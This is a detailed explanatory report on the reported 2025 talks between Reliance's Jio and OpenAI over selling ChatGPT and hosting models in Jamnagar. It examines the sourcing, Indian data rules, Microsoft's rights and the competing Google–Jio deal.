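# The reported Reliance–OpenAI talks on distributing ChatGPT and hosting models in India

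## What Reliance and OpenAI each had to offer in early 2025

In March 2025 the American technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, had discussed selling its products through Jio, the mobile carrier of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. It also reported that Reliance had discussed running OpenAI's models on servers in India. In December 2025 the Indian business daily The Economic Times reported that the two companies had failed to reach an agreement, according to Hsiao's *OpenAI reportedly in talks with TCS to build AI data infrastructure*. Both publications relied on unnamed sources.

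### Reliance and Jio

Mukesh Ambani chairs Reliance Industries ("Reliance"), whose businesses include oil refining, retail, media and telecoms. Reliance could mainly offer an AI company access to the customers of Jio, its telecoms business. Jio had 482.1 million customers at the end of December 2024, according to Reliance's *Consolidated Results for Quarter Ended 31st December, 2024* (2025), and 488.2 million three months later, according to *Digital Services*, the telecoms chapter of its annual report.

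Jio won most of these people with cheap data. It opened in 2016 with months of free calls and data, then kept its prices low. In Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024), Ambani told shareholders that Jio's data cost a quarter of the global average and a tenth of the price in developed countries. In *Facebook Invests $5.7 Billion in India's Jio Platforms*, Facebook executives Fischer and Mohan (2020) credited Jio with bringing more than 388 million people online in under four years. That figure is close to Jio's total subscriber count at the time, so it includes people who had switched from other carriers.

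Low prices also mean that Jio earns little from each customer, an average of 203.3 rupees (about $2.40) a month in the last quarter of 2024. ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month, more than eight times as much. After Jio raised its tariffs in mid-2024, its customer count fell from the roughly 490 million that Ambani cited that August to 478.8 million at the end of September. The company attributed the dip to "SIM consolidation", meaning that people with more than one SIM card gave one up, and growth resumed by December. Jio could therefore offer a product to nearly half a billion people, but it could not expect many of them to pay US prices for it.

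Jio had experience adding services to its phone plans. In August 2024 it promised users up to 100 gigabytes of free cloud storage, and by the time of the annual report it was working with SpaceX to offer Starlink satellite internet. Reliance's retail arm had 19,102 stores and 338 million registered shoppers. Semafor's *OpenAI, Meta explore deal with India’s Reliance* (2025) noted that many regard Ambani as a close ally of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and suggested that a partnership with him could reassure officials who feared that foreign technology firms would hurt Indian ones.

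Other American companies had wanted this before OpenAI. In April 2020 Facebook, now Meta, put $5.7 billion into Jio Platforms, the Reliance subsidiary that holds Jio, and became its largest minority shareholder. Its stake was 9.99%, according to IndBiz's *FB acquires 9.99% of Reliance Jio for US$5.7bn* (2020), an Indian government notice. The partners planned to connect WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, with JioMart, Reliance's online shopping business, while remaining free to compete elsewhere. Three months later Google agreed to pay $4.5 billion for 7.73% of Jio Platforms and to develop a low-cost smartphone with Jio, as it announced in *Bringing internet access to millions more Indians with Jio*. Google also took a seat on the board alongside Facebook, according to Phartiyal, Verma and Dave's *Google backs Reliance's Jio Platforms with $4.5 billion India investment* (2020).

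Meta (then Facebook) and Google together bought nearly 18% of Jio Platforms in 2020. By 2025 both were also building AI models that competed with OpenAI's. Nothing in the 2020 announcements barred Jio from selling a rival's chatbot, but OpenAI had no comparable stake in the company, and Reliance later signed AI agreements with both Meta and Google.

### The Jamnagar plan

Reliance's other asset was an unfinished data centre. Reliance's AI plans began with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. In September 2023 the two agreed to develop a language model trained on India's languages and to build computing infrastructure that NVIDIA (2023) described as more than ten times as powerful as India's fastest supercomputer. Inc42, an Indian business news site, reported that Ambani had also pledged 2,000 megawatts of AI-ready computing capacity that year, across several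 kinds of site.

Ambani named a location for the plan in August 2024, when he told shareholders that Reliance would build "gigawatt-scale" data centres in Jamnagar, the town in Gujarat where it has its main refinery, and power them with its own green energy. He wanted Reliance to have the world's lowest cost for inference, which means running a model to answer requests. He also said that Reliance would bring in advanced models from global technology companies, which a company like OpenAI could supply.

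Two months later Ambani appeared in Mumbai with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Reliance was by then building a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat that would use Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia’s Huang teams with Asia’s richest man on Blackwell AI hub* (Rai, 2024). Akash Ambani, Mukesh's son and the chairman of Jio's operating company, then promised to complete the AI infrastructure in Jamnagar within 24 months, TelecomTalk reported in *Reliance AI Infrastructure in Jamnagar to Be Built in 24 Months*.

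Most later articles repeat the figure of three gigawatts, which comes from a Bloomberg report of January 2025, reprinted as *Billionaire Ambani plans world's biggest data centre in India* (2025). Its sources asked for anonymity because the details were not public. The same month, Entrepreneur India quoted a statement that gave the size as one gigawatt, "expandable to multiple gigawatts". Either size would have exceeded the estimated capacity of all India's data centres combined, which was under one gigawatt according to TechRadar's *India's richest person wants to build the world's largest data center*. But in March 2025 Reliance could offer OpenAI only future capacity, on a schedule that ran to about the end of 2026 or later.

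### OpenAI's position in India

OpenAI had the opposite problem: plenty of Indian users and very little else in the country. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit that India was OpenAI's second-largest market by number of users and that the number had tripled in a year, according to Reuters' *India now OpenAI’s second largest market, Altman says*. (A year later he put it at 100 million a week, still second to the United States, as noted in Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026).)

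Most of those users seem to have stayed on the free version. Inc42's *OpenAI, Meta In Talks With Reliance For AI Partnerships* described India as a price-sensitive market that contributed very little to OpenAI's revenue. It gave no subscriber count, so the claim that few Indians paid is inferred from revenue. The inference is plausible because ChatGPT's $20 price is far higher than the $2.40 that a month of Jio costs.

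OpenAI had no computing capacity of its own in India either. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit in Delhi, in which the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the court lacked jurisdiction. In January 2025 it told the court that it had "no office or permanent establishment in India" and that the servers holding its training data were abroad, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI tells India court ChatGPT data removal will breach US legal obligations*. The Delhi High Court had framed the jurisdiction question on the basis that OpenAI's servers were in the United States. OpenAI had a legal interest in stressing its absence from India, but it would have taken a large risk by misstating this in court.

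### Distribution, hosting and "keeping AI in India"

The talks covered distribution and hosting, which do not depend on each other. Distribution means selling an AI product through another company to its customers, either alone or in a bundle. Jio might, for instance, include a ChatGPT subscription in a phone plan, collect the money with the phone bill and pass an agreed share to OpenAI. Hosting means running a model on servers in a particular place, whoever owns them. A Jio customer could use ChatGPT on a server in Texas, and Reliance could rent servers in Jamnagar to OpenAI without selling any subscriptions.

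Hosting is also where the language gets loose, because people use "keeping AI in India" for at least three different arrangements.

The least demanding form of hosting is storage, or data residency, which needs no AI chips in India. The provider keeps customers' saved conversations, files and account details on disks in India. When a user types a question, though, the text may still go to a server abroad, where the model works out an answer.

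Local inference requires more than local storage, because the provider has to run a copy of the model on AI chips inside the country. For OpenAI, this would mean installing its most valuable property, the numerical weights that make up a trained model, in a building that a partner might own. OpenAI would also need enough chips there to handle the busiest hour of the day. A provider could also run inference locally without storing data locally, for example by answering a request in Mumbai and saving the conversation in Virginia.

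Training produces a model's weights and ties up very large clusters of chips for weeks or months. A company can train a model in one country and then run copies of it anywhere. In 2023, Reliance and Nvidia announced a project to train a language model. By contrast, Reliance reportedly discussed local inference with OpenAI, and nobody reported a plan to train OpenAI's models in Jamnagar. According to Inc42, the aim of running the models locally was to keep Indian customers' data inside the country.

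In the ANI case, OpenAI told the court that it stored data and trained its models outside India, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT data stored outside India, copyright act does not apply* (2025). These statements do not establish where the models computed their answers to Indian users.

### What Indian rules required

In early 2025, no general rule required a chatbot company to store Indians' data in India, though two press reports suggested otherwise. Inc42 wrote that Reliance executives had talked to government officials about "data localisation mandates" that oblige foreign AI companies to store Indians' data locally. *OpenAI, TCS In Advanced Talks For Landmark AI Partnership In India* (Kanchwala, 2025) also referred to "stringent data localisation mandates" from the Indian government. A reader would wrongly conclude from these reports that OpenAI was breaking the law or about to.

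Parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the government had not yet brought its main provisions into force. Section 16 of the act allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The detailed rules were still a draft for consultation, as Reliance Industries noted in its annual report. One clause of the draft would let the government require certain companies to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. The government would designate these companies based on the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. The final rules of November 2025 kept the clause and gave companies 18 months before most of their duties begin.

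Some industries faced stricter rules. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, though they may process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. A bank choosing an AI service would have had good reason to ask where its data went, and local hosting would have made that question easier to answer. But neither the central bank's rule nor the 2023 act required OpenAI to run or train its models in India.

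Officials had expressed wishes but had not imposed requirements. After meeting Altman in February 2025, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that India wanted to create the whole range of AI technology, from chips to models and apps, and that OpenAI was willing to collaborate on all of it. The "mandates" in the press are therefore best understood as a possibility that both companies had to plan for. Reliance stood to gain from any such mandates, since foreign AI companies would have needed space in Indian data centres.

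### Microsoft's rights

Microsoft also had a say in part of this. It was OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing, and according to Inc42 it held the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models to businesses through an application programming interface (API). An API is the paid connection that lets a company's own software send requests to a model. A bank might use one to have a model draft replies to customers inside the bank's app, without anyone opening ChatGPT.

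Reliance was reportedly considering reselling OpenAI's API to its corporate customers, which would have conflicted with Microsoft's right. Selling ChatGPT subscriptions through Jio would not obviously have done so, because a subscription is a finished product and involves no API. Microsoft had also stated in January 2025 that OpenAI's API ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so Reliance could not have served the API from Jamnagar unless Microsoft agreed to an exception or rented the machines itself.

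These terms have since loosened. A new agreement in October 2025 kept the API on Azure but let OpenAI run its other products on any cloud. Another change to the contract in April 2026 let OpenAI sell all its products, including the API, through any cloud provider. If The Economic Times was right, the talks with Reliance had been over for months by then.

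## What was reported between March and September 2025

Almost everything public about the talks comes from three news reports. The Information published two, in March and June 2025, and The Economic Times published one that September. Other outlets mostly summarised these reports, and some overstated how certain the claims were.

### The Information's report of 22 March

The Information published *OpenAI and Meta Seek AI Alliance With India's Reliance*, by Sri Muppidi and Amir Efrati, on a Saturday. The reporters based their account of the OpenAI talks on two people "who spoke to executives at both companies". These people could have been advisers or investors, and they may not have attended any of the meetings. Reuters called them "sources familiar with the matter" in its summary, so its readers could not tell that the account might be second-hand.

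According to these two people, OpenAI and Reliance executives had spoken several times "in recent months" about a product and sales partnership. OpenAI wanted Reliance's businesses, such as Jio, to distribute or sell its AI, possibly including ChatGPT. A Meta employee told the reporters that Meta had its own plans to build AI businesses with Reliance, so OpenAI may have been competing with a company that already owned part of Jio.

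OpenAI wanted distribution, while Reliance had discussed three other ideas. Dey and Shah's Reuters story, *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports*, mentions two of them. Reliance might sell OpenAI's models to its business customers through an API, and it might host and run the models itself so that local customers' data could stay in India. A Reuters brief, *OpenAI And Meta Seek AI Alliance With India's Reliance* (2025), reports that Reliance had also discussed selling data-centre capacity to OpenAI and Meta.

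The evidence for hosting is weaker than for distribution. MT Newswires' *Microsoft-backed OpenAI, Meta Aim for AI Partnership With Indian Conglomerate Reliance* (2025) attributes the distribution plan to two of The Information's sources and the idea of running models in Jamnagar to only one.

It is also unclear who Reliance had discussed these ideas with. "Reliance has discussed" could equally describe a negotiation with OpenAI or a meeting of Reliance's own managers. TelecomTalk's *OpenAI, Meta in Talks with Reliance for AI Expansion in India* removed the ambiguity without any new source, writing that Reliance was "in talks with both OpenAI and Meta" about running their models in Jamnagar.

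Under the API idea, Reliance would have bought access from OpenAI and resold it to Indian companies, perhaps together with its own cloud services. This plan conflicted with Microsoft's resale rights. Reliance could have resold access without owning any AI chips, as long as the requests went to servers that someone else ran.

### Running OpenAI's models or renting it the space

Two of Reliance's ideas would put the chips in Jamnagar. In one, Reliance would run OpenAI's models. In the other, it would sell capacity to OpenAI, which would run the models itself. The reports do not describe the terms of either.

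| | Reliance runs the models | OpenAI rents capacity and runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Reliance has a copy on machines it controls | OpenAI controls the copy, inside Reliance's building |
| Customers' questions and files | Pass through Reliance's systems | Pass through OpenAI's systems |
| Chips, building and power | Reliance pays, and earns the money back from users | OpenAI pays rent, and may buy the chips itself |
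| Unused capacity | Reliance loses money | OpenAI loses money, if it has signed a fixed lease |

OpenAI had good reason to prefer renting. It keeps the weights of its leading models secret, and anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without paying. Contracts and encryption reduce that risk, but OpenAI would still have had to rely on Reliance's security and staff. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, but the two companies had worked together for years.

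Meta had much less to lose from letting Reliance run its Llama models, because it let outsiders download their weights. In August 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture to sell Llama-based services to Indian businesses, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025).

Running the models itself would have been the more ambitious business for Reliance. It could have set its own prices and told an Indian bank that no foreign company would handle its customers' questions, but it would have had to buy expensive chips before knowing how many customers would come. Renting capacity to OpenAI on a long lease would have been less risky, but Reliance would have learned less about the customers. The contract would also have needed separate terms to keep Indian data in India, because OpenAI could have used the Jamnagar chips for users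 in other countries while sending Indian questions elsewhere.

In June 2026, Meta also agreed to lease a 168-megawatt facility that Reliance would build in Jamnagar (The Free Press Journal, 2026). OpenAI had announced in February that it was turning to the Tata Group for data-centre capacity in India (OpenAI, 2026).

### The price cut

The March report also said that OpenAI was considering a much lower price for ChatGPT in India, a plan that may have been unrelated to Reliance. According to Inc42, OpenAI's top executives had told employees about it. Reuters put the cut at 75% to 85%, which would have lowered the $20 monthly plan to between $3 and $5.

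This would have made a sale through Jio more plausible. But even at $3, ChatGPT would have more than doubled an average Jio customer's monthly bill, so a mass-market bundle would have needed a further discount or a subsidy from one of the companies.

Dey and Shah noted that it was not clear whether OpenAI had mentioned the price cut to Reliance. The Information evidently also reported the cut separately, since its reporter's page lists an item headed "OpenAI Considers Price Cut for ChatGPT in India". Outlook Business' *OpenAI, Meta Seek AI Partnership with Reliance* put the cut in the same paragraph as the partnership and called it "likely", which none of the sources had said. According to Vishwakarma's *OpenAI in talks with Ambani's Reliance, others*, OpenAI had introduced cheaper subscriptions for India by September 2025. It did not need an agreement with Jio to do so.

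### The Information's report of 11 June

In June, Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI had talked to Reliance and two other possible investors about the next instalment of a $40 billion fundraising led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The other two were the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates that already owned shares in OpenAI. The report cited two people familiar with the fundraising, who said each investor could put in at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

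Meenaktshi relayed the news for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI has discussed raising money from Saudi Arabia, Indian investors*. A longer version added that Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and that none of the five organisations involved (OpenAI, PIF, Reliance, MGX and SoftBank) had immediately responded. The Information had also reported that OpenAI was discussing raising at least $100 million each from the American investment firms Coatue and Founders Fund. Reliance was therefore one of several potential investors, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI favoured it over the others.

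Still, an investment could have helped the other talks. Facebook's 2020 investment in Jio Platforms came with a plan to connect WhatsApp and JioMart. Reliance might have expected something similar in return for its money, such as favourable terms for selling ChatGPT, although the June report describes only the fundraising.

The two companies reportedly discussed an investment by Reliance in OpenAI, but neither has announced one, and no later report of one has come to light. This does not quite rule out an investment, because OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish a list of its shareholders. A few hundred million dollars would also have been a modest sum for Reliance, which made a net profit of $9.5 billion in the year to March 2025.

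### The Economic Times' report of 9 September

On 1 September 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was looking for local partners to build a data centre in India with a capacity of at least one gigawatt, citing people who asked not to be named because the information was private (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion*, 2025). Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large AI data centres, which it had announced in January as a $500 billion plan for the United States.

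Eight days later The Economic Times named some of the possible partners, reporting that OpenAI had begun preliminary talks with four Indian data-centre companies: Sify Technologies, Yotta Data Services, E2E Networks and CtrlS Datacenters. The talks had covered each company's capacity, site locations and access to power. OpenAI had also been talking to Reliance for more than six months. Storyboard18's *OpenAI in talks with Indian data centre firms and Reliance* (2025) attributes this to an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter" and to a government official whom the newspaper quoted but did not name.

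The official said that the government had told OpenAI to invest "at least a few billions" of the Stargate money in India and to store Indian users' data there. According to Vishwakarma, the government reasoned that local processing would make the service faster and bring OpenAI into line with Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which already had large data centres in India or were expanding them. The official had an interest in the outcome, and therefore a reason to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was expected to spend billions in India.

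By then, OpenAI had met part of the request without Reliance. In May it had started letting customers store their prompts and files in India, although its models still processed them abroad. Customers who only wanted local storage therefore no longer had to wait for the Jamnagar data centre.

Headlines suggested that Reliance was negotiating to host Stargate, but summaries of the Economic Times article are less clear. Outlook Business' *Stargate Project May Land in India as OpenAI Holds Talks* describes the Reliance discussions as separate from those with the four data-centre companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Weighs Indian Partners for Stargate*, the Reliance talks concerned possible partnerships on using AI across various industries, and Reliance had made no final commitments. Reliance's plans for Jamnagar made it an obvious candidate to host Stargate,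 but The Economic Times may have been describing a wider and vaguer conversation.

The reported budgets also look too small for a one-gigawatt data centre. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions budgets that "could run into hundreds of millions of dollars", while Google was expected to spend $6 billion on a one-gigawatt site in Andhra Pradesh. A few hundred million dollars might have paid for a much smaller first stage, or for renting capacity that someone else had built. Either would explain why OpenAI was asking four ordinary data-centre operators how much space they had.

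The March and September reports agree on when the talks began. The September report put the start more than six months before 9 September, so by early March at the latest, and The Information had reported on 22 March that there had been several conversations in recent months. Altman's visit to Delhi in February would also fit, though neither report links the talks to it. Because The Economic Times appears to have had its own sources, the matching dates add some support to the claim that the two companies were talking, but little to the particular proposals reported in March. By September the published accounts no longer mentioned selling ChatGPT through Jio, and they do not explain whether the companies had dropped the idea or the newspaper's sources knew more about data centres.

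Counting articles would greatly exaggerate the evidence. TelecomTalk said that Bloomberg and Reuters had "also reported" the March story, but Reuters was summarising The Information, and the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald then printed the Reuters text. Verdict (2025) also took its account of the proposals from The Information's report. The evidence that Reliance and OpenAI talked at all comes from two publications and a handful of unnamed people. Muppidi wrote or co-wrote both articles in The Information, so some of her sources may have been the same.

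### What the companies said, and what Reliance had to say

In March, Dey and Shah reported that Meta declined to comment and that OpenAI and Reliance did not immediately respond. Two days later, MT Newswires had received no reply from Microsoft, Meta or Reliance. In September, CtrlS declined to comment, the other three data-centre companies did not answer questions, and OpenAI and Reliance made no public statement. No public confirmation or denial from OpenAI or Reliance during these months has come to light.

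OpenAI was free to stay silent, but Reliance is listed in India, which has an unusually explicit rule about rumours. Since June 2024, the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has required the 100 largest listed companies to confirm, deny or clarify certain press reports. It extended the rule to the next 150 that December, as set out in an earlier circular. A company must respond within 24 hours, but only if the report meets several conditions in the amended Regulation 30(11), which Mondaq quotes.

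The report has to appear in the "mainstream media". The *Industry Standards Note on verification of market rumours*, which companies must follow, lists the publications that count. The Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) drew up the note with two other business associations. The Economic Times is on the list and so is Reuters, as long as the article is not behind a paywall. The Information is not on the list, so its March and June articles would not have triggered the rule by themselves, but free Reuters summaries of them could have.

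The report must also be specific. The reports about OpenAI probably were, since the note's examples of a specific rumour include one company being in talks with another, named company about a "strategic collaboration" or about buying a stake. But the event must also be impending, which the note defines as "imminent, close at hand or about to happen", and a few months of exploratory conversations hardly fit that definition.

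Finally, the share price has to move by a minimum percentage from the previous day's close. The threshold is 3% for shares that cost 200 rupees or more, as Reliance's did, and 4% or 5% for cheaper shares, according to SEBI's *Facilitating uniform approach in verification of market rumours by equity listed entities*. The exchanges adjust it when the whole market has moved by 1% or more in early trading. SEBI said it wanted to stop false stories from distorting share prices, so a company doesn't have to respond to a rumour that has little effect on its share price. Reliance was worth roughly $200 billion in March 2025, so a report about selling chatbot subscriptions would have had to change its market value by about $6 billion in a day before the company had to respond.

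The exchanges can also send a company questions about a press story, and Reliance does reply to them. On 4 March 2025, less than three weeks before the first report about OpenAI, Reliance Industries' *News Clarification* (2025) answered a query about possible penalties for delays to a battery plant. The Week (2026) reported that Reliance's shares fell by more than 5% in January 2026 after Bloomberg reported that tankers of Russian oil were heading for the Jamnagar refinery, and that the exchanges asked for an explanation. Reliance Industries' *News Clarification* (2026) disputed the Bloomberg story and denied that it had moved the share price. No similar filing about OpenAI is known. The most likely explanation is that the OpenAI reports never met the conditions, so Reliance's silence is poor evidence of whether they were true.

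A filing might not have revealed much anyway. For deals at an early stage, up to and including a non-binding letter of intent, the note provides a standard reply in which the company says it "evaluates various strategic opportunities in the ordinary course" and has nothing to disclose. The company need not name the other party until the deal is much further along. Reliance had used similar language before the rule took effect. In February 2024 an exchange asked it about a report that it had signed a binding merger agreement with Disney for their Indian media businesses. Reliance replied on 27 February that it was "unable to comment on media speculation" (Reliance Industries, *News Clarification*, 2024). The two companies announced the merger the next day.

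## How the talks reportedly failed and Google reached Jio's customers first

OpenAI kept expanding in India while reportedly talking to Reliance. On 7 May 2025, about six weeks after the first report of the talks, it began offering data residency there, as well as in Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025), the offer was for organisations using the API, ChatGPT Enterprise (for companies) or ChatGPT Edu (for education). To have OpenAI store their prompts and uploaded files in India, they had to set up a new ChatGPT workspace or API project and choose India as the storage location.

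The offer left out everyone on the free plan or a personal subscription, the people Jio could have reached. It also didn't include local inference. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes running a model in a region as a separate service from storing data there, and lists India for storage. When OpenAI announced local inference for some ChatGPT business customers in January 2026, they could choose the US or Europe, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). An Indian bank that wanted ChatGPT to run inside the country still had a reason to want a data center like Jamnagar.

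OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan for individual users, on 18 August, at first only in India. It cost 399 rupees a month including sales tax, according to the company's announcement, which TelecomTalk quoted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the price at about $4.55 in a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces a new ChatGPT Go plan in India at Rs 399/month*.

That is within the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI had reportedly discussed in March, but the March report concerned a cut to the $20 plan, whereas Go was a new plan between that one and the free version. Go's limits on messages, image creation and file uploads were ten times those of the free version.

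OpenAI then made Go free for a year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported the plan on 28 October, two days before Google and Reliance announced their own giveaway. Go normally cost 399 rupees a month, not 399 rupees a year as the article states. The offer opened on 4 November to coincide with OpenAI's first DevDay Exchange developer event in India.

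OpenAI has since replaced its web page about the promotion with a general description of the plan, *What is ChatGPT Go?*, so the original terms given here come from press reports. New users and people on the free plan could sign up, while people on other paid plans first had to cancel and wait for their billing period to end, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025). Everyone who signed up had to add a payment method, even though OpenAI would charge nothing for 12 months. Existing Go subscribers who had joined on the web or through Google Play had their next bill postponed by a year, and OpenAI reserved the right to end the offer without notice, according to BestMediaInfo's *Free ChatGPT Go in India* (2025).

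The payment requirement suggests OpenAI hoped many of these people would start paying when the year ended. It also meant OpenAI dealt with them directly rather than through a phone company.

### Reliance's agreements of August 2025

On 29 August, eleven days after OpenAI launched Go, Mukesh Ambani announced a new subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, at Reliance's annual shareholders' meeting. The subsidiary would build AI infrastructure and sell AI services, according to Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025). Ambani wanted it to serve fields such as education, healthcare and agriculture at prices every Indian could afford, and to employ its own researchers and engineers, according to The Week's *RIL's AI push* (2025). He also announced agreements with Google and Meta that day.

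Google agreed to set up a cloud region, a local group of data centres that provides cloud services, in Jamnagar. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the region as "built for and dedicated to Reliance", according to The Week's *Technology takes centre stage, Mukesh Ambani-led Reliance plots massive AI push* (2025). Google would supply the computing and the AI, Reliance the clean power, and Jio the network. The stated purpose was to help Reliance use AI in its own businesses, from energy and retail to telecoms and financial services. The plan was narrower than the one reported in March, in which Reliance would have run OpenAI's models for outside customers. Google Cloud was already Reliance's largest supplier of public cloud services.

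The joint venture with Meta was closer to the March proposals. Reliance Industries said the venture would offer a platform for companies to adapt and run Meta's Llama models, and ready-made tools for work such as sales, customer service and finance. The venture could run both on a rented cloud, on a customer's premises or on its own infrastructure. Reliance could then sell an AI product to Indian businesses, with some choice over where it ran, without needing OpenAI's permission.

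The two companies committed about 855 crore rupees (about $100 million), with 70% from Reliance and 30% (about $30 million) from Meta. Reliance gave these percentages as shares of the funding, and ownership would normally match them. Some later accounts got Meta's share wrong, including Hindustan Times' *TCS, OpenAI said to be in advanced talks to build AI infrastructure*, which described Meta as investing $100 million in the Jamnagar data centre. In August the venture still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete the deal in the last quarter of the year.

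### The Google–Jio agreement of 30 October

Two months later, Google and Reliance announced the kind of consumer deal that OpenAI had reportedly wanted. Eligible Jio customers would be able to use the MyJio app to claim 18 free months of Google AI Pro, a paid plan for Google's Gemini chatbot and related tools. According to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), the offer was worth 35,100 rupees per user. The plan gave customers more use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the most capable model in the Gemini app, and of Google's image and video generators. It also included two terabytes of online storage and greater access to NotebookLM, a study and research tool.

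Customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans got the offer first. The two companies described the next stage differently. Reliance promised to extend the offer to "every Jio customer nationwide" as quickly as possible. Google executives Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025), in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, promised it to "every eligible Jio user" and described it as an offer for people on Jio's Unlimited 5G plans. Many Jio customers were on cheaper plans, so the word "eligible" could exclude a very large number of people. Google's wording is probably more reliable, since Reliance also used "eligible" elsewhere in its announcement. Requiring a 5G plan would also have benefited Jio by giving customers a reason to move to a more expensive plan.

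The agreement had two other parts, both for organisations. Reliance would work with Google Cloud to give Indian organisations more access to tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs for training and running AI models. The companies did not announce how many chips this involved, where they would be or who would own them. Reliance Intelligence would also promote Gemini Enterprise, a platform where a company's employees can create and use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Reliance Intelligence also planned to offer its own ready-made agents there.

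| | Reported proposals involving OpenAI, March 2025 | Announced with Google, August and October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Jio might sell or distribute ChatGPT | Eligible Jio customers get Google AI Pro free for 18 months |
| Businesses | Reliance might resell OpenAI's models through an API | Reliance Intelligence promotes Gemini Enterprise and adds its own agents |
| Computing | Reliance might run OpenAI's models in Jamnagar, or sell OpenAI capacity | Google sets up a cloud region in Jamnagar for Reliance, and the two widen access to TPUs |

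The consumer parts match closely. The business parts are less alike, because Gemini Enterprise is a finished product for a company's staff, not an API. The computing parts are even less alike, and neither Google nor Reliance promised that Gemini would answer Jio customers' questions from servers in India.

Jio had a competitive reason to find an AI partner that autumn, whatever had happened with OpenAI, because its rival Airtel was already giving customers a free subscription to Perplexity, an AI search service. Phone companies and AI companies also have fairly obvious things to offer each other. Jio's deal with Google is therefore not enough to conclude that Google took over a deal drafted for OpenAI.

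### Comparing the prices

Spread over 18 months, 35,100 rupees is 1,950 rupees a month, the normal Indian price of Google AI Pro given in Business Today's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Go in India for Rs399 a month* (2025). The table converts currencies at about 88 rupees to the dollar, the rate implied by Brockman's post.

| Plan | Rupees a month | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's $20 plan after the cut discussed in March | About 260 to 440 | 3 to 5 |
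| ChatGPT Go at launch | 399 | 4.55 |
| ChatGPT Go under the November offer | 0 for 12 months | 0 |
| Google AI Pro, normal price | 1,950 | About 22 |
| Google AI Pro for eligible Jio customers | 0 for 18 months | 0 |

Go normally cost about a fifth as much as Google's AI Pro, though AI Pro was more comparable to ChatGPT's $20 plan. The giveaways removed Go's price advantage for anyone who qualified for both. A 20-year-old on a Jio 5G plan could get AI Pro free for 18 months, Go free for a year, or both.

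The 35,100-rupee figure is a retail value and a poor guide to what the deal cost. If all of Jio's roughly 488 million customers had claimed the offer, its retail value would have been about $195 billion, nearly as much as Reliance was worth in March 2025. Google's cost was the computing and storage that people used, plus any lost sales to customers who would otherwise have paid. Few Jio customers were likely to pay 1,950 rupees a month for a chatbot, so the lost sales were probably small. The companies did not disclose whether Reliance paid Google anything.

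### The report of 4 December

On 4 December 2025, The Economic Times reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the rival Tata Group's IT services company. OpenAI was considering leasing at least 500 megawatts from HyperVault, TCS's new data-centre business, to train and run its models in India. (The agreement OpenAI announced in February 2026 starts with 100 megawatts.) The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's earlier talks with Reliance had not led to a deal.

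Other outlets retold this in different words. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and TCS in advanced talks to launch Stargate India* (2025) said the talks "stalled", CIO Insider's *OpenAI in Talks With TCS to Begin Stargate India Chapter* (2025) said they reached an "impasse", and Hindustan Times said they "fell through". Hsiao wrote that the companies "failed to reach an agreement", and Business Today's *OpenAI in talks with TCS to develop AI infrastructure in India* (2025) also reported no agreement. None of these five accounts gives a reason.

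Two other reports come closer to giving a reason. According to EnterpriseAM's *OpenAI is in advanced talks with TCS on an AI partnership*, the companies "failed to agree on terms", which could just mean that there was no deal. Only Kanchwala, in The Free Press Journal, cited The Economic Times as reporting that "disagreements over commercial terms" had held up the talks. If The Economic Times had reported such a dispute prominently, more outlets would probably have repeated it. Kanchwala may have picked up a detail that the rest left out, or may have turned a vaguer phrase into an explanation, so it is unclear whether The Economic Times gave a reason at all.

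It is also unclear exactly what failed. EnterpriseAM described the Reliance talks as exploratory discussions about access to computing infrastructure, and none of these accounts mentions selling ChatGPT through Jio. The companies could have failed to agree on a data centre without ever seriously negotiating over phone plans. The best evidence that the distribution idea had lapsed is that Jio started giving away Gemini, though that didn't rule out Jio selling ChatGPT as well.

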